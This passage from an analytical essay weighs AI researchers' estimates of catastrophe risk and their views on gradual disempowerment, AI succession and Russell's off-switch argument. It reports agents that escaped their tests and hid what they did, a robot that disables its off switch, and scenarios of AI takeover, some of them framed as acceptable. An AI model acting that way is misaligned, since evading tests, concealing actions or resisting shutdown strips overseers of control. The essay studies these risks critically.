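Ng's 0.1 per cent has to cover every leading system for a hundred years. If developers release ten of them a year, there will be a thousand, and each can have only about a one in a million chance of going rogue. He supports his estimate by pointing out that advanced systems already know that people want them to obey the law and do no harm. But a system can know this and do something else. The agents that escaped from their tests in 2026 tried to hide what they had done, which suggests that they had some idea people would object. (None of them was trying to wipe out humanity, so they aren't examples of Ng's first step.)

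The estimate for the other AI systems also looks too low. If several companies train their systems in similar ways, the systems that are supposed to raise the alarm may share the fault. Ng's estimate for the last step is more defensible, because killing every person would be hard. But his figure then leaves out a future in which people survive and permanently lose control.

| Goes rogue | Others fail to stop it | Can kill everyone | Result |
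|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 1% | 1 in 10,000,000 |
| 10% | 1% | 1% | 1 in 100,000 |
| 10% | 50% | 1% | 1 in 2,000 |
| 10% | 50% | 10% | 1 in 200 |

Ng distrusts averages of expert opinion because people tend to overestimate the chance of disasters they can picture vividly, and he quotes the psychologist Daniel Kahneman on this. The warning is fair, but his own method is biased in the opposite direction, because every extra step lowers the product and any route to catastrophe that nobody thought of counts as zero.

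He gave no number for an AI-designed pathogen. He expected an early warning, because drug companies would be able to produce many new cures quickly and cheaply before a terrorist group could make a weapon. The warning could come late, though, because drug companies, unlike terrorists, have to spend years showing that a new drug is safe and works.

In September 2026, after Jacob Coxon's resignation post, Ng told Bloomberg TV that warnings of human extinction from AI were "much more science fiction than science" and that the industry was again stoking fear to win publicity and shape regulation. Constantin (2026), in *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction*, disagreed that there was a campaign, having found people imitating each other's posts but no coordination. Ng doesn't seem to have updated his 2023 figure.

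### Fei-Fei Li: more urgent problems

Fei-Fei Li disagrees with Hinton too, but she doesn't give a probability of catastrophe. In Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *AI is at an inflection point, Fei-Fei Li says*, she says of his warnings, "I absolutely respect that", and agrees that people should discuss them, but she finds them less convincing than he does. *AI Pioneer Fei-Fei Li*, a notice from Stanford HAI, which she co-directs, quotes her as more concerned about "the risks that are here and now".

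At the Computer History Museum in September 2024, Fei-Fei Li said that hyperbole about existential harm ignores that AI is a physical system, housed in data centres and tied to human society. She was equally impatient with people who think AI is all good, because people have used every tool in history to do harm. According to the museum's *Fei-Fei Li Talks AI*, the risk that worries her most is ignorance.

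AI can't run without chips, electricity and people to maintain them, which gives people some control over it. But to use that control, they have to know which computers a system is running on, and a model that escapes from a test may end up in someone else's data centre. Bengio points out that people who depend on a system may also resist turning it off.

Li discussed the subject again on Bloomberg's programme The Circuit in August 2026. According to NetEase's *AI越来越强，人却越来越怕* (2026), a Chinese account of the interview, she thinks Silicon Valley's stories about extinction and machines ruling over people distract from real policy work, and that anyone who claims to know best what is good for humanity is dangerous. She didn't attribute the public's fear to ignorance. She said AI gives people dignity when it helps them do something new and takes it away when it is meant to replace them at work.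 She runs World Labs, which has raised $1 billion to build AI that understands physical space, so she has a commercial stake in how the public sees the technology.

Ng agrees with her about distraction and told the Senate that Congress and the White House have limited time for AI. But lawmakers don't always have to choose between the two kinds of risk, because some measures help with both. Constantin points out that one paragraph of the EU's AI Act covers disinformation and cyberattacks as well as loss of control.

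When they do have to choose, they need at least a rough probability. If Ng's one in ten million is right, the expected number of deaths among eight billion people is 800, and almost any present harm deserves more attention. If the probability is 5 per cent, the expected number of deaths is 400 million. Li's priorities make sense if she thinks the risk is tiny, or if she thinks nobody can do much about it yet, but she hasn't said which she believes.

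### Jeff Clune and David Duvenaud

Jeff Clune signed the 2023 statement on extinction, which contains no probability. A copy of Wikipedia's *P(doom)* article lists estimates by about thirty people, but none by Clune. Such lists are unreliable. This one gives Bengio's estimate as 50 per cent, but according to its footnote, that is the chance he gives of AI reaching human-level abilities within a decade.

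People sometimes quote Duvenaud's probability of doom as 85 per cent, a number from the title of the Doom Debates podcast episode *Top AI Professor Has 85% P(Doom)* (2025). The title does not define doom or give a time frame. Duvenaud was much more precise in an interview with Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, recorded in August 2025. He defined doom as being able to see by 2100 that almost everything he valued was gone. People might not literally be dead, he said, but might have been forced to become poor digital copies that never run. He put the chance of this at "something like 70% to 80%".

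Duvenaud used to lead a team at Anthropic that tested models for alignment. He still worries about a sudden AI takeover, but his estimate is high mainly because of competition. Every kind of animal so far has had to evolve into something unrecognisable or die out, and he thinks people are in the same position. He expects that, by default, something more competitive will replace them, and that it will probably care about little except growth.

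Wiblin then asked what the number would be if Duvenaud thought a future full of competing intelligent beings was a good one, even without people. Duvenaud said only 5 or 10 per cent, which is the chance he gives that a single stable power takes over and locks in the wrong values. If he also counts that outcome as doom by his own standards, 60 to 75 percentage points of his estimate depend on his values, and someone who agreed with all his predictions but not those values could give a number that much lower.

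He calls his own standard parochial because he cares very much whether he and his family die. Most people probably share that standard, and few would deny that everyone's death would be a catastrophe, even if interesting machines came afterwards.

Duvenaud's figure of 70 to 80 per cent is also less certain than it sounds, because most of it depends on whether competition or a single power will win. He told Wiblin that this question is "wide open in my mind" and that nobody should take his answer to it very seriously.

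### Losing control without a revolt

Much of Duvenaud's thinking comes from *Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper he wrote with Jan Kulveit and others. Explaining the paper to 80,000 Hours, he said that people could lose control of the future even if developers solve alignment and every AI does what its owner wants.

Duvenaud's scenario starts with people losing their jobs. Economists object that there is always more work to do, and that people can earn something by doing whatever they are least bad at compared with machines. Duvenaud accepts this in principle, but he thinks employing people will be more trouble than it's worth. Suppose a person can check ten contracts a day and an AI charges 10 cents for each. The person's work is then worth a dollar a day. If supervising them and fixing their mistakes costs five dollars a day, no company will hire them even for free. Hospitals would face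 similar pressure, since letting a human operate would seem irresponsible when a machine is safer.

Governments would then have less reason to look after their citizens. In Duvenaud's view, Western states have treated people well for the last 200 or 300 years because the states needed them, and because freedom and private property were the best way to achieve growth. If most people lived on a universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone, they could get ahead only by campaigning for a bigger share. Politics would become unstable, and a government that shuts its citizens out may do better than one that listens to them.

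Soldiers matter for the same reason. Today the leader of a coup has to persuade many armed people to go along with it, and they may refuse. With an army of robots, the leader would only need to control the accounts that give the robots orders.

Kulveit developed the part of the argument about culture. In the past, a group with harmful enough customs tended to die out or adopt better ones. Duvenaud's example is the Cathars, a Christian sect that, as he describes it, rejected violence and sex. This pressure is weaker in a rich world with a single global culture. AI systems will also produce more and more of what people read and watch, and will increasingly talk to each other, so ideas that do people no good could spread.

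Aligned AI doesn't automatically prevent any of this. Many people who make clickbait know it wastes their viewers' time, but those who switch to something better lose their audience. Obedient AI assistants would only help these people make more effective clickbait.

This might be pleasant for a long time. Duvenaud imagines people living in luxury apartments with cheap goods and excellent services while the machine economy doubles again and again. In his scenario, the trouble starts when land or energy runs short and somebody asks why one family should keep an acre when the same resources could support millions of digital minds. He notes that property taxes already push old people out of houses bigger than they need.

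The most important objection is that people would see this coming, because they would have loyal AI advisers, far better at forecasting than any human expert, who could tell them how to vote and which deals to refuse. Duvenaud calls this the biggest reason for hope. But he answers that people can foresee a disaster and still fail to coordinate against it, as they did before the First World War. He also doubts that governments will let ordinary citizens have fully loyal AI, because it would help them organise an effective protest or a coup. Citizens would get a limited version of the AI that officials could use without restrictions.

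Wiblin also objected that people will own the machines and so receive the profits. Duvenaud replied that the English aristocracy owned the land and had all the political connections, yet mostly missed out on the wealth of the Industrial Revolution. This example is less alarming than his argument requires, because although the aristocrats lost their power, many of their descendants are still alive and comfortable. Duvenaud admitted that he didn't have "a slam-dunk story" for why people couldn't go on collecting a small rent forever.

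He thinks reserving part of the Earth for people would take some global authority able to make promises on everyone's behalf, even though space offers so much more room. Similarly, a city with one government can protect a nearby forest and the monkeys in it, but without that government, each new household takes another piece of the forest. People have a lot of influence now but coordinate badly, and he fears they will have lost that influence by the time better coordination is possible.

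Countries that depend on oil revenue partly test the idea that governments look after people only when they need their labor. Many are autocracies, which fits the idea. But several of these autocracies pay their citizens generously, and Norway was a democracy before it found oil and still is. Pensioners in rich democracies also do well without working, though they can vote and have working relatives. So good institutions can outlast the conditions that produced them, at least for some decades. The process Duvenaud describes therefore seems possible but not nearly inevitable, particularly by 2100.

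Gradual disempowerment would also be hard to detect. Some of his colleagues are working on a Gradual Disempowerment Index, but the obvious measures are ambiguous, because a person who lets an AI make more decisions could be gaining power or giving it away. He compares people to a turkey whose farmer seems kind because he feeds it every day, but eventually kills it.

Duvenaud thinks people will most likely lose some influence gradually and then lose the rest quickly, through a coup or a failure of alignment. When Wiblin asked him to divide his probability between slow and sudden catastrophe, he gave only the total.

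### Declining to give a number

Andrew Ng gave no probability in his letter of June 2023, but he wrote that he "struggles to see" a meaningful risk, so he clearly did not think the probability was as high as 10 per cent. His calculation six months later confirmed this.

Others think nobody has good enough grounds for an estimate. In 2011, Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, was asked how likely human extinction was within a year of something like human-level AI. He answered, "I don't know. Maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and added that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate, according to *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*. Legg's view is far from Ng's, and even a 5% chance would justify enormous precautions.

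Li is closer to making a judgement about priorities, which someone could hold alongside almost any probability of catastrophe. A doctor in a crowded emergency room might treat a broken leg before discussing a patient's risk of cancer, without thinking the risk is small. People may also refuse to give a number because they worry about its effect. The same compilation warns that high estimates could become a self-fulfilling prophecy if the public takes them to mean that nothing can prevent a catastrophe.

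These differences matter when averaging the experts' estimates. Suppose that three scientists say 10, 20 and 75 per cent and two others decline to answer. The average of the three is 35 per cent. If the other two privately think the risk is practically zero, the average of all five is about 21 per cent. If they have no estimate, no number, including zero, would be correct for them.

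## Richard Sutton and Jürgen Schmidhuber: AI will succeed humanity, and this need not be a catastrophe

David Duvenaud's probability of doom would be much lower if he thought, as Richard Sutton does, that a future without people could be good. Sutton expects succession, in which AI replaces humanity as the leading form of intelligence, and he wants people to take pride in it. Jürgen Schmidhuber also expects AI to far surpass humanity, but he thinks people will survive because the AIs will be busy elsewhere. Neither has published a useful probability of catastrophe, though both have made clear that they aren't worried.

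### Predicting replacement and judging it

Splitting the probability into two factors shows how someone can expect replacement and still consider a catastrophe unlikely:

P(catastrophe) = P(succession) × P(it is bad, given succession)

This covers only catastrophes that come with succession. A pathogen designed with AI's help could kill billions of people without putting AI in charge.

Suppose that Ann and Ben both give succession a 90 per cent chance and also agree on what would follow it.

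| What follows succession | Chance, given succession | Does Ann call it a catastrophe? | Does Ben? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People live on safely beside the AIs | 30% | no | no |
| People die out, and the AIs lead rich lives of their own | 60% | yes | no |
| People die out, and the AIs do nothing but multiply | 10% | yes | yes |

Ann's probability of catastrophe is 0.9 × 0.7, or 63 per cent, and Ben's is 0.9 × 0.1, or 9 per cent. They agree on every prediction, so no discovery about AI would make their probabilities converge.

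Ben's 9 per cent is still close to Hinton's public range, though. To get near zero, he also has to be confident that the AIs will do something worthwhile once people are gone. If he put the chance that they would only reproduce at 1 per cent, his total would fall to 0.9 per cent.

Schmidhuber is optimistic mostly because he predicts that people will survive. Sutton's optimism depends much more on his values, because he could accept a future without people if what replaced them was better.

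### Sutton's four steps

The roboticist Hans Moravec held this view long before deep learning succeeded. In *Mind Children* (1988), he argued that intelligent machines would outgrow people and that people should think of the machines as their descendants. He later wrote that humanity ought to give these machines every advantage and "bow out when we can no longer contribute".

In "AI Succession", a talk he recorded for a conference in Shanghai in July 2023, Sutton similarly argued that people should prepare for succession but not fear it. According to Rifat's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, Sutton called it arrogant to presume that human goals are the best ones at a session in Toronto the same year. He thought some AIs might be more like citizens than tools, though not systems such as self-driving cars. He also warned that AIs kept in an inferior position might eventually assert themselves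 as humanity's successors.

In September 2025 he gave Dwarkesh Patel, the host of the Dwarkesh Podcast, a version in four steps:

1. No government or organisation gives humanity a single dominant point of view, and people don't agree on how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually figure out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at human-level intelligence, so they will reach superintelligence.
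4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

Sutton called these steps "clear and sure to happen" and concluded that succession to AI, or to "AI-enabled, augmented humans", is inevitable. Including augmented humans makes his conclusion easier to accept, because he would count a world run by people with computers linked to their brains as succession, while many people wouldn't say humanity had been replaced.

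Even if each of the four steps had a 95 per cent chance of being right, given the ones before it, the chance that all four were right would be 0.95⁴, or about 81 per cent, so the conclusion would not be inevitable.

Nobody controls humanity as a whole today, and Sutton's argument requires this to remain true. But governments that agree on little else have limited nuclear tests and phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Stopping superintelligence would be harder, since a country that cheated could gain far more, and a treaty might only delay it. Sutton also campaigns against central control of AI, which helps preserve the condition that he says makes succession inevitable.

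Researchers will probably work out how intelligence functions one day, but developers could build superintelligence without knowing this, just as they built today's language models without understanding much of what goes on inside them. Sutton doubts that language models will reach superintelligence. He thinks they represent roughly a quarter of intelligence, according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, and he has co-founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that keep learning from their own experience.

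There is also no good reason to think that the human brain, which runs on about 20 watts and has to fit through a birth canal, is the best possible thinking machine. Whether researchers build a better one is partly a matter of choice, and Sutton's confidence that they will rests on the assumption that nobody can stop them all.

The claim that the most intelligent beings gain power is the least secure, for the same reasons that apply to Hinton's version. AIs also can't legally own anything at present. They could gain resources if owners let them make decisions, if governments gave them rights, or if they took what they wanted. People would have some say in the first two cases, so the outcome would depend on laws as well as intelligence.

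Sutton says that AI will inevitably succeed humanity, but he has given no probability or date for this. His published probabilities are for the arrival of human-like AI. BetaKit's *New Turing Award winner Richard Sutton calls doomers "out of line"* reported that in March 2025 he put the chance that somebody would be able to create such AI at one in four by 2030 and one in two by 2040.

### From "inevitable" to "acceptable"

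Something can be inevitable and still be bad. Everybody dies, but a death at thirty is a tragedy, and doctors are right to try to prevent it. Sutton doesn't deny this. He told Patel that succession could have "good outcomes as well as less good outcomes, bad outcomes". He therefore needs a reason beyond inevitability to feel positive about succession.

Part of that support is a history of the universe in four stages. Dust formed stars, stars made planets, planets gave rise to life, and life is now giving rise to designed beings. Sutton calls people, animals and plants replicators, meaning that they can copy themselves without understanding how they work. People can have intelligent children, for example, without knowing what intelligence is. He argues that engineers who design a mind do understand it, so they can change it in ways and at speeds that replication doesn't allow. He thinks people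 should be proud of starting the fourth stage.

Today's AI systems don't fit Sutton's account well. A company can copy a language model perfectly while understanding little of how it works, which by his definition makes the model more like a replicator than a designed mind. The agents he wants to build could be even harder to understand, because they would keep changing after release. If the reason for pride is that people understand the minds they are creating, they have good reason to wait to create them until they understand them.

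Humanity could be both vital to the history of the cosmos and expendable, as the first stage of a rocket is to a launch. Landymore sees a contradiction here in *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*, but the real problem with welcoming AI as humanity's successor is that coming later doesn't make something better. The stars will eventually burn out, and that isn't worth celebrating just because it is the universe's next stage.

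Sutton also thinks the present state of the world is "pretty bad", which makes him open to change. Patel replied that a Russian in the 1900s could have been just as unhappy with the tsar, and should still have asked what kind of change the revolutionaries wanted. *Turing Award winners warn against current AI developments*, from heise online, quotes Sutton as saying that many things are going wrong in the world, but "too much intelligence is not one of them".

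Sutton also answers that most people never had much control anyway. They don't decide who has nuclear weapons, and he often feels that citizens have little control over their own states. The Trajectory's 2024 podcast interview with him, *Richard Sutton*, is subtitled "Humanity Never Had Control in the First Place". He would rather people worked on their own goals and looked after their families than insisted on how the whole future should go, since other people will want a different future and fight over it.

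This is sensible advice about things nobody can influence. But the few people who do control nuclear weapons need food and clean air, and many of them have children, so they have strong reasons to keep the planet habitable. AIs might have none of these reasons.

### AIs as offspring

Sutton told Patel that people can choose to see AIs as their offspring and celebrate their achievements, or to see them as alien and be horrified. He found it odd that such a strongly held feeling could be a choice.

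But calling AIs our offspring wouldn't change what they do. Patel pointed out that the Nazis were humans too, and that people would worry about handing power to a future generation of Nazis, no matter how closely related they were.

In a Wall Street Journal interview that Landymore quotes, Sutton asked whether parents would want a button to turn off a child who does the wrong thing. If AIs have feelings, this is a serious moral question, and Sutton told his Toronto audience that it would be unethical to treat powerful AIs as slaves. The comparison is much weaker as an argument about safety. Children inherit most of their parents' emotions, grow up slowly among people they depend on, and can't make a million copies of themselves. Even so, every society has some way of restraining children who grow up to be dangerous.

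Patel suggested treating AIs as good parents treat their children. He said parents shouldn't plan for a son to become president, but they do try to teach him to be honest and to refuse harmful requests. Sutton asked whether there were any values that everyone could agree on. Patel thought not, but said this doesn't stop people from giving their children a good education. Sutton agreed that teaching general principles made sense, and added that any change should be "voluntary rather than imposed on people".

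If Sutton is serious about succession being voluntary, that condition protects people better than anything else in his argument. A voluntary succession couldn't involve killing or dispossessing anyone who objected, and billions of people probably would object. But a succession that will happen whatever people want isn't voluntary. Sutton can consistently call succession both inevitable and voluntary only if he expects nearly everyone to accept it eventually, or if the AIs leave the people who refuse in peace.

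### The case against centralised control

In the abstract of a talk, *The future of AI*, Sutton writes that the politics of AI "parallels the politics of people". In both cases he wants to avoid central control based on fear. According to BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against "centralized control" of AI regulation based on fear*, he said at a 2025 conference in Edmonton that calls to pause AI, align it with people's goals or limit its computing power were like tariffs, economic sanctions and controls on speech. He prefers "decentralized cooperation", in which people or machines with different goals work together because they all benefit.

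Sutton has a point about the danger of central control, which also worries Bengio. But he conceded that humans often "suck" at cooperation, and cooperation among people with different goals usually depends on courts and police to stop those who would rather steal than trade. It also works best when everyone has something to offer, and Duvenaud expects people to have less and less to offer as machines improve.

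The comparison between alignment and control of speech is also flawed because a censor interferes with opinions that people already have. In reinforcement learning, Sutton's own field, an agent's goal comes from the reward that somebody has chosen. Even developers who wanted to leave an AI free would first have to choose what to reward, so they can't avoid influencing its goals.

Although Sutton thinks the most intelligent beings will gain power whatever anyone does, he told BetaKit that "the doomers are out of line and the concerns are overblown", and that his greatest fear is that AI will become a scapegoat for the world's problems. But he said he wouldn't work on military AI, and that people shouldn't be eager to build AI that projects force.

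### Schmidhuber: the resources are in space

Jürgen Schmidhuber decided as a boy to build an AI smarter than himself so that he could retire and let it solve the problems he couldn't. In *Falling Walls*, a 2017 essay in Scientific American, he predicted that curious AIs would invent their own goals and quickly improve themselves. They would then leave for space, which is hostile to people but suits robots. Nearly all the raw materials are there, and so is nearly all the energy, since Earth receives less than a billionth of the sun's light. Self-copying robot factories would transform the solar system, and then the whole galaxy within a few hundred thousand years.

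Schmidhuber has repeated this forecast many times. In TelecomTV's *Moonshot*, a report on one of his talks, he says that the AI civilisation will set its own goals and begin expanding this century. In organism.earth's *All quotes from Jürgen Schmidhuber’s*, he expects the near future to centre on people, before AIs spread to places where people can't follow.

Some people might try to join the expansion by uploading their minds to computers. Schmidhuber thinks this is physically possible, but he also thinks uploaded minds would have to change beyond recognition to compete. He tells his readers not to think of humans as "the crown of creation". But none of this requires anyone to die. People could stay on Earth and live much as before, though they would no longer matter much to the rest of the universe.

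He told Deutsche Telekom that this expansion was why he was "not worried at all". He has come closest to stating a probability in *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI*, from around 2011. Asked how likely it was that badly made AI would wipe out humanity, he said, "Low for the next few months." This was probably a joke, and it rules out almost nothing. In his next answer, he gave a high probability that, over the next few decades, an AI at or below human level would improve itself to massively superhuman intelligence within hours or days. LeCun's low estimate depends on rejecting this kind of jump.

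### Why AIs might leave people alone

Schmidhuber's main argument for safety is that beings are mostly interested in others like themselves, because they can cooperate or compete with them. In BCG's *Looking into the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, he says that politicians are interested in other politicians and frogs in other frogs. He argues that superintelligent AIs would likewise be interested in each other and pay people little attention. Humans are smarter than ants but haven't set out to kill them all, and there are still far more ants than humans.

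The same argument implies trouble during the transition. While AIs are only slightly more capable than people, people would be the beings most like them, and so their most likely competitors as well as collaborators. AIs would become indifferent to people only later, once the gap in capability was enormous.

He has also argued that AIs will protect people because they find them interesting. The Hindu headlined a 2017 interview with him *AIs won't really rule us, they will be very interested in us*. A podcast summary on VoiceRank reports that he expects superintelligent AI scientists to be fascinated by their own origins and motivated to protect life. Schmidhuber reconciles this fascination with the idea that AIs will ignore people as people ignore ants by saying, in the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Juergen Schmidhuber*, that AIs will be fascinated by life at first and lose interest once they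 understand it.

This follows from his theory of artificial curiosity, in which an AI rewards itself for learning something new about the world. Suppose it tries to predict what people in a village will do and is wrong 40 per cent of the time. If a month of study cuts its error rate to 30 per cent, it earns a reward. Once its errors stop falling, the rewards stop and it moves on to another subject.

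An AI's curiosity about people would keep them safe only if the AI also cared what happened to them. People might remain interesting for a very long time, since human societies keep changing, but scientists who are fascinated by mice also dissect them. A curious AI could protect people as a source of knowledge, run experiments on them, or keep only records and a few samples.

### Who gets Earth's resources

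People have wiped out many species without hating them. The first settlers of New Zealand hunted the moa, a group of giant flightless birds, to extinction for food. At Sutton's session in Toronto, Google's Blaise Agüera y Arcas said that there are "virtually zero instances" in history of smarter beings exterminating less smart ones. That may be true of deliberate extermination, but it isn't true of unintended extinctions like the moa's.

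Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, expects something similar from AI. He said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that if AIs don't care about people and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect".

Schmidhuber can reply that AIs would gain little by exploiting Earth. An AI civilisation that collected all the other sunlight and left Earth its share would lose less than a billionth of its energy, and asteroids are easier to mine than a planet with strong gravity. Soares's co-author, Eliezer Yudkowsky, has answered that a billionaire doesn't give a stranger $77 just because it is a similarly tiny share of his fortune. The small size of the loss would protect people only if the AIs cared about them at least a little.

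The abundance of space also says little about what happens first. AIs will begin on Earth, where all the power plants, mines and chip factories are. People now use about 20 terawatts of power (a terawatt is a trillion watts), while sunlight reaches Earth at about 174,000. Suppose that a machine economy starts at today's power use, doubles it every year and stays on the planet. The number of years until it uses 1 per cent as much power as the sunlight provides is

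log₂(1,740 / 20) ≈ 6.4.

If that power came from nuclear reactors, the waste heat alone would warm the planet roughly as much as doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. Less than seven years later, the machines would give off as much heat as Earth receives from the sun, and people couldn't survive on the surface. Growth could well be slower, but the danger would remain as long as it was cheaper to expand on Earth than in space.

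If Schmidhuber's own forecast is right, restraint is less likely. He expects a huge variety of AIs with partly conflicting goals to compete intensely, and thinks it unrealistic that a single one will dominate. Most of them could leave Earth alone, but one that didn't could do great damage unless the others stopped it. The others might do so, particularly if some are still fascinated by life, but people's survival would then depend on which AIs won the conflict, and the size of the galaxy would do little to protect them.

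### If people die out

Many people would call human extinction a catastrophe no matter how wonderful the successors were. Eight billion people would die, and the successors' existence would not compensate them. If a gang killed a family and a happier family moved into the house, few people would say that things had turned out well. Hinton also prefers to side with humans.

Sutton says that there is nothing "sacred" about humanity and that most species go extinct. Everyone alive today will die eventually, and parents generally accept that their children will outlive them. If people gradually chose to have fewer children over several centuries and left the world to AIs, AIs could succeed humanity without anyone being killed. Some people would still mourn the end of humanity, but this would be very different from everyone dying in the same year. But Sutton's argument doesn't guarantee that succession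 would be this slow. He thinks there is a 50% chance that human-like AI will be possible by 2040, when most people alive today will probably still be alive.

Others object that favouring humans is a prejudice. Jaron Lanier, a virtual-reality pioneer and a critic of this view, told The Wall Street Journal that some AI researchers think a "mind virus" makes people favour their own species. He thought that few people believed this but that they were very influential. The entrepreneur Daniel Faggella wants people to build a "worthy successor" and doubts that moral value will always belong to humans.

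They are right that an AI's suffering could matter even though it isn't human, but a person can care about other beings without agreeing to die for them. The philosopher Bernard Williams discussed a similar case in his essay "The Human Prejudice", in which wise and well-meaning aliens conclude that the universe would be better without humans. He thought people could reasonably take their own side without having to justify it from a standpoint outside humanity.

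In his most quoted remark on extinction, Sutton told The Wall Street Journal that if humanity really was holding the universe back from being the best it could be, "I think it would be OK". Landymore's headline presents views like this as a secret hope that AI will wipe out humankind. That is unfair to Sutton, who has been quite open about his views and expressed no such hope. His condition also seems very unlikely to be met. If Schmidhuber is right that almost all the universe's resources are far from Earth, eight billion people on one planet can hardly be holding the universe back.

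Someone who accepts replacement in principle still has to ask whether the successors would experience anything. If AIs have no feelings, their scientific discoveries and expansion across the galaxy would mean nothing to anybody. Ben, in the earlier example, thought there was a 60 per cent chance that people would die out and AIs would lead rich lives. If he thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that those AIs would be unconscious, half of that 60 per cent becomes a catastrophe by his own standards. His probability of catastrophe then rises from 9 per cent to 0.9 × (0.1 + 0.3), or 36 per cent.

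### Andrew Barto

Andrew Barto, Sutton's former supervisor, talks about AI much more like an engineer than Sutton does, and he signed the 2023 statement on extinction. When the two won the Turing Award in March 2025, Barto told the Financial Times that releasing software to millions of people without safeguards "is not good engineering practice". Weatherbed's *Latest Turing Award winners again warn of AI dangers* reports that the winners compared this practice to "building a bridge and testing it by having people use it". Barto also complained that business incentives motivate the companies.

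This doesn't mean that Barto expects a catastrophe, and he has given no probability of one. Axios' *Pioneers of reinforcement learning named Turing award winners* (2025) reports that both he and Sutton believe current fears about AI are overblown, although they accept that very intelligent systems could cause significant upheaval. Barto saw many opportunities to improve people's lives, "assuming sufficient caution is taken". He could think the fears are overblown and still stand by the 2023 statement, because a risk can deserve serious attention even if the public exaggerates it.

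The two men differ more over alignment. Sutton asks whether AIs should have to share human goals. Barto hopes that reinforcement learning can teach an AI the values of the people who use it, but he admits that he has no prescription for doing so. He called alignment "a non-trivial problem" in an interview with IBM (Brodsky, *Pioneering reinforcement learning researcher contemplates AI's future*). He wants developers to specify rewards carefully so that a system doesn't do something unexpected and harmful. On Barto's view, a goal that the designers never intended is a fault, while Sutton might regard it as a sign of independence.

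Barto also told Brodsky that he doesn't see the use of making human-level intelligence a goal. He would rather understand how human intelligence works and use reinforcement learning for practical purposes, such as robots that help people with disabilities. Sutton's argument, by contrast, assumes that researchers won't stop at human-level AI, and Barto has no say over the companies that are trying to build it.

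## Stuart Russell: asking for proof of low risk instead of an estimate

Stuart Russell has warned for decades that AI could wipe out humanity, but he doesn't seem to have ever said how likely he thinks this is. He thinks developers should have to prove that the risk is below a set limit before they are allowed to build the technology, and he suggests a limit of about one in a hundred million a year. The worried scientists and several company leaders estimate that the risk is around a million times higher than that.

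Russell comes from an older tradition than deep learning. *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the textbook he wrote with Peter Norvig, builds on logic, probability and decision theory (the study of how to choose well when the outcome is uncertain). Researchers in this tradition like to specify a system's objective and then prove things about the system. Russell is in effect asking the AI companies to do the same.

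### Other people's probabilities

The best evidence that Russell has no figure of his own is his testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over the company's change from a nonprofit into a business. Musk hired Russell as an expert witness. In a deposition on 2 December 2025, a lawyer asked Russell whether there was any scientifically reliable way to put a percentage on the risk of extinction. PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI* quotes his reply that he couldn't say where the well-known estimates come from. He said that the economist Daron Acemoglu talks about 25 per cent and "I don't know where he gets that from", except that it is Acemoglu's best guess. He added that Hinton, Bengio and the heads of Anthropic, Google and Google DeepMind were all in this range, and that a percentage is hard to give partly because nobody understands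 how the systems work.

OpenAI tried to keep Russell from testifying. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI calls Stuart Russell a "doomer" in court*, its lawyers called his views "speculative" and "alarmist", although Altman had signed the same 2023 statement on extinction as Russell. The judge allowed Russell to testify about the power of AI, its risks and the companies' incentives, but excluded his opinion that the risks could become "potentially catastrophic". *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, explains that this opinion relied on other people's extinction probabilities, which Musk's side had confirmed Russell did not adopt as his own.

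The judge was right that repeating a guess doesn't turn it into expert evidence. But Russell mostly uses these figures to show that the people in charge of building the technology can't vouch for its safety, which holds even if the figures are worthless as measurements. *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* (Whitworth, 2025), an interview with Russell, lists Dario Amodei of Anthropic at 25 per cent, Musk at 20 and Sundar Pichai of Google at 10.

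Russell has given a subjective probability on another subject, telling Whitworth that there was a 75 per cent chance that the AI investment bubble would burst, but he has described the risk of extinction only in words. NDTV's *Significant Chance Of Causing Human Extinction* attributes the phrase in its title to him, but he presented this as the opinion of the technology's developers when he backed the campaign against superintelligence in October 2025. In an earlier interview, Russell told Whitworth that his concern was not a "visceral fear". When Whitworth asked again four years later, in 2025, he said, "It feels quite a lot closer."

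### What a fixed objective leaves out

Russell's slides *Safe AI* (2023) describe what he calls the standard model of AI, in which a machine is intelligent to the extent that its actions can be expected to achieve its objectives. People supply the objective and the machine looks for the best way to achieve it. Russell worries that people can never list everything they care about, and that a machine very good at achieving an incomplete objective will sacrifice whatever is missing from it.

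Suppose a company tells a machine to grow as much wheat as possible on 100 hectares of land, 30 of which are woods, but doesn't mention the woods. A mediocre planner might leave them alone because clearing them is complicated. A perfect planner would clear every tree, because its objective rewards any extra wheat and gives the woods no value. A more competent machine therefore does more damage. The company could add the woods to the objective, but then the machine might drain the stream or empty the neighbours' wells.

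Somebody could try to switch the machine off at this point, but a machine with a fixed objective has a reason to prevent that. Russell gave the example of a coffee-fetching robot in his 2019 exchange with LeCun. The robot places no value on survival itself, but as Russell puts it, you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. If there is any chance of an interruption, however small, the robot does better by disabling its off switch first, provided that doing so doesn't hinder the task.

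The robot in this example treats being switched off by a person the same as being struck by lightning, because both stop the coffee from arriving. It has no reason to consider whether the person knows something it doesn't.

### The off-switch game

Russell's alternative is a machine that tries to do what people want but isn't sure what that is. He and three colleagues worked out a simple case in *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016). In it, a robot can act without asking, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait while a person decides whether to switch it off.

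Suppose the robot is deciding whether to fetch coffee when the only open café charges $40 a cup. It assigns an 80 per cent chance to the person wanting the coffee anyway, with a value to her of 10, and a 20 per cent chance to her being furious, with a value of −30.

- If it fetches the coffee without asking, the expected value is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−30) = 2.
- If it switches itself off, the value is 0.
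- If it asks and waits, she lets it go when she wants the coffee and stops it when she doesn't, so the expected value is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8.

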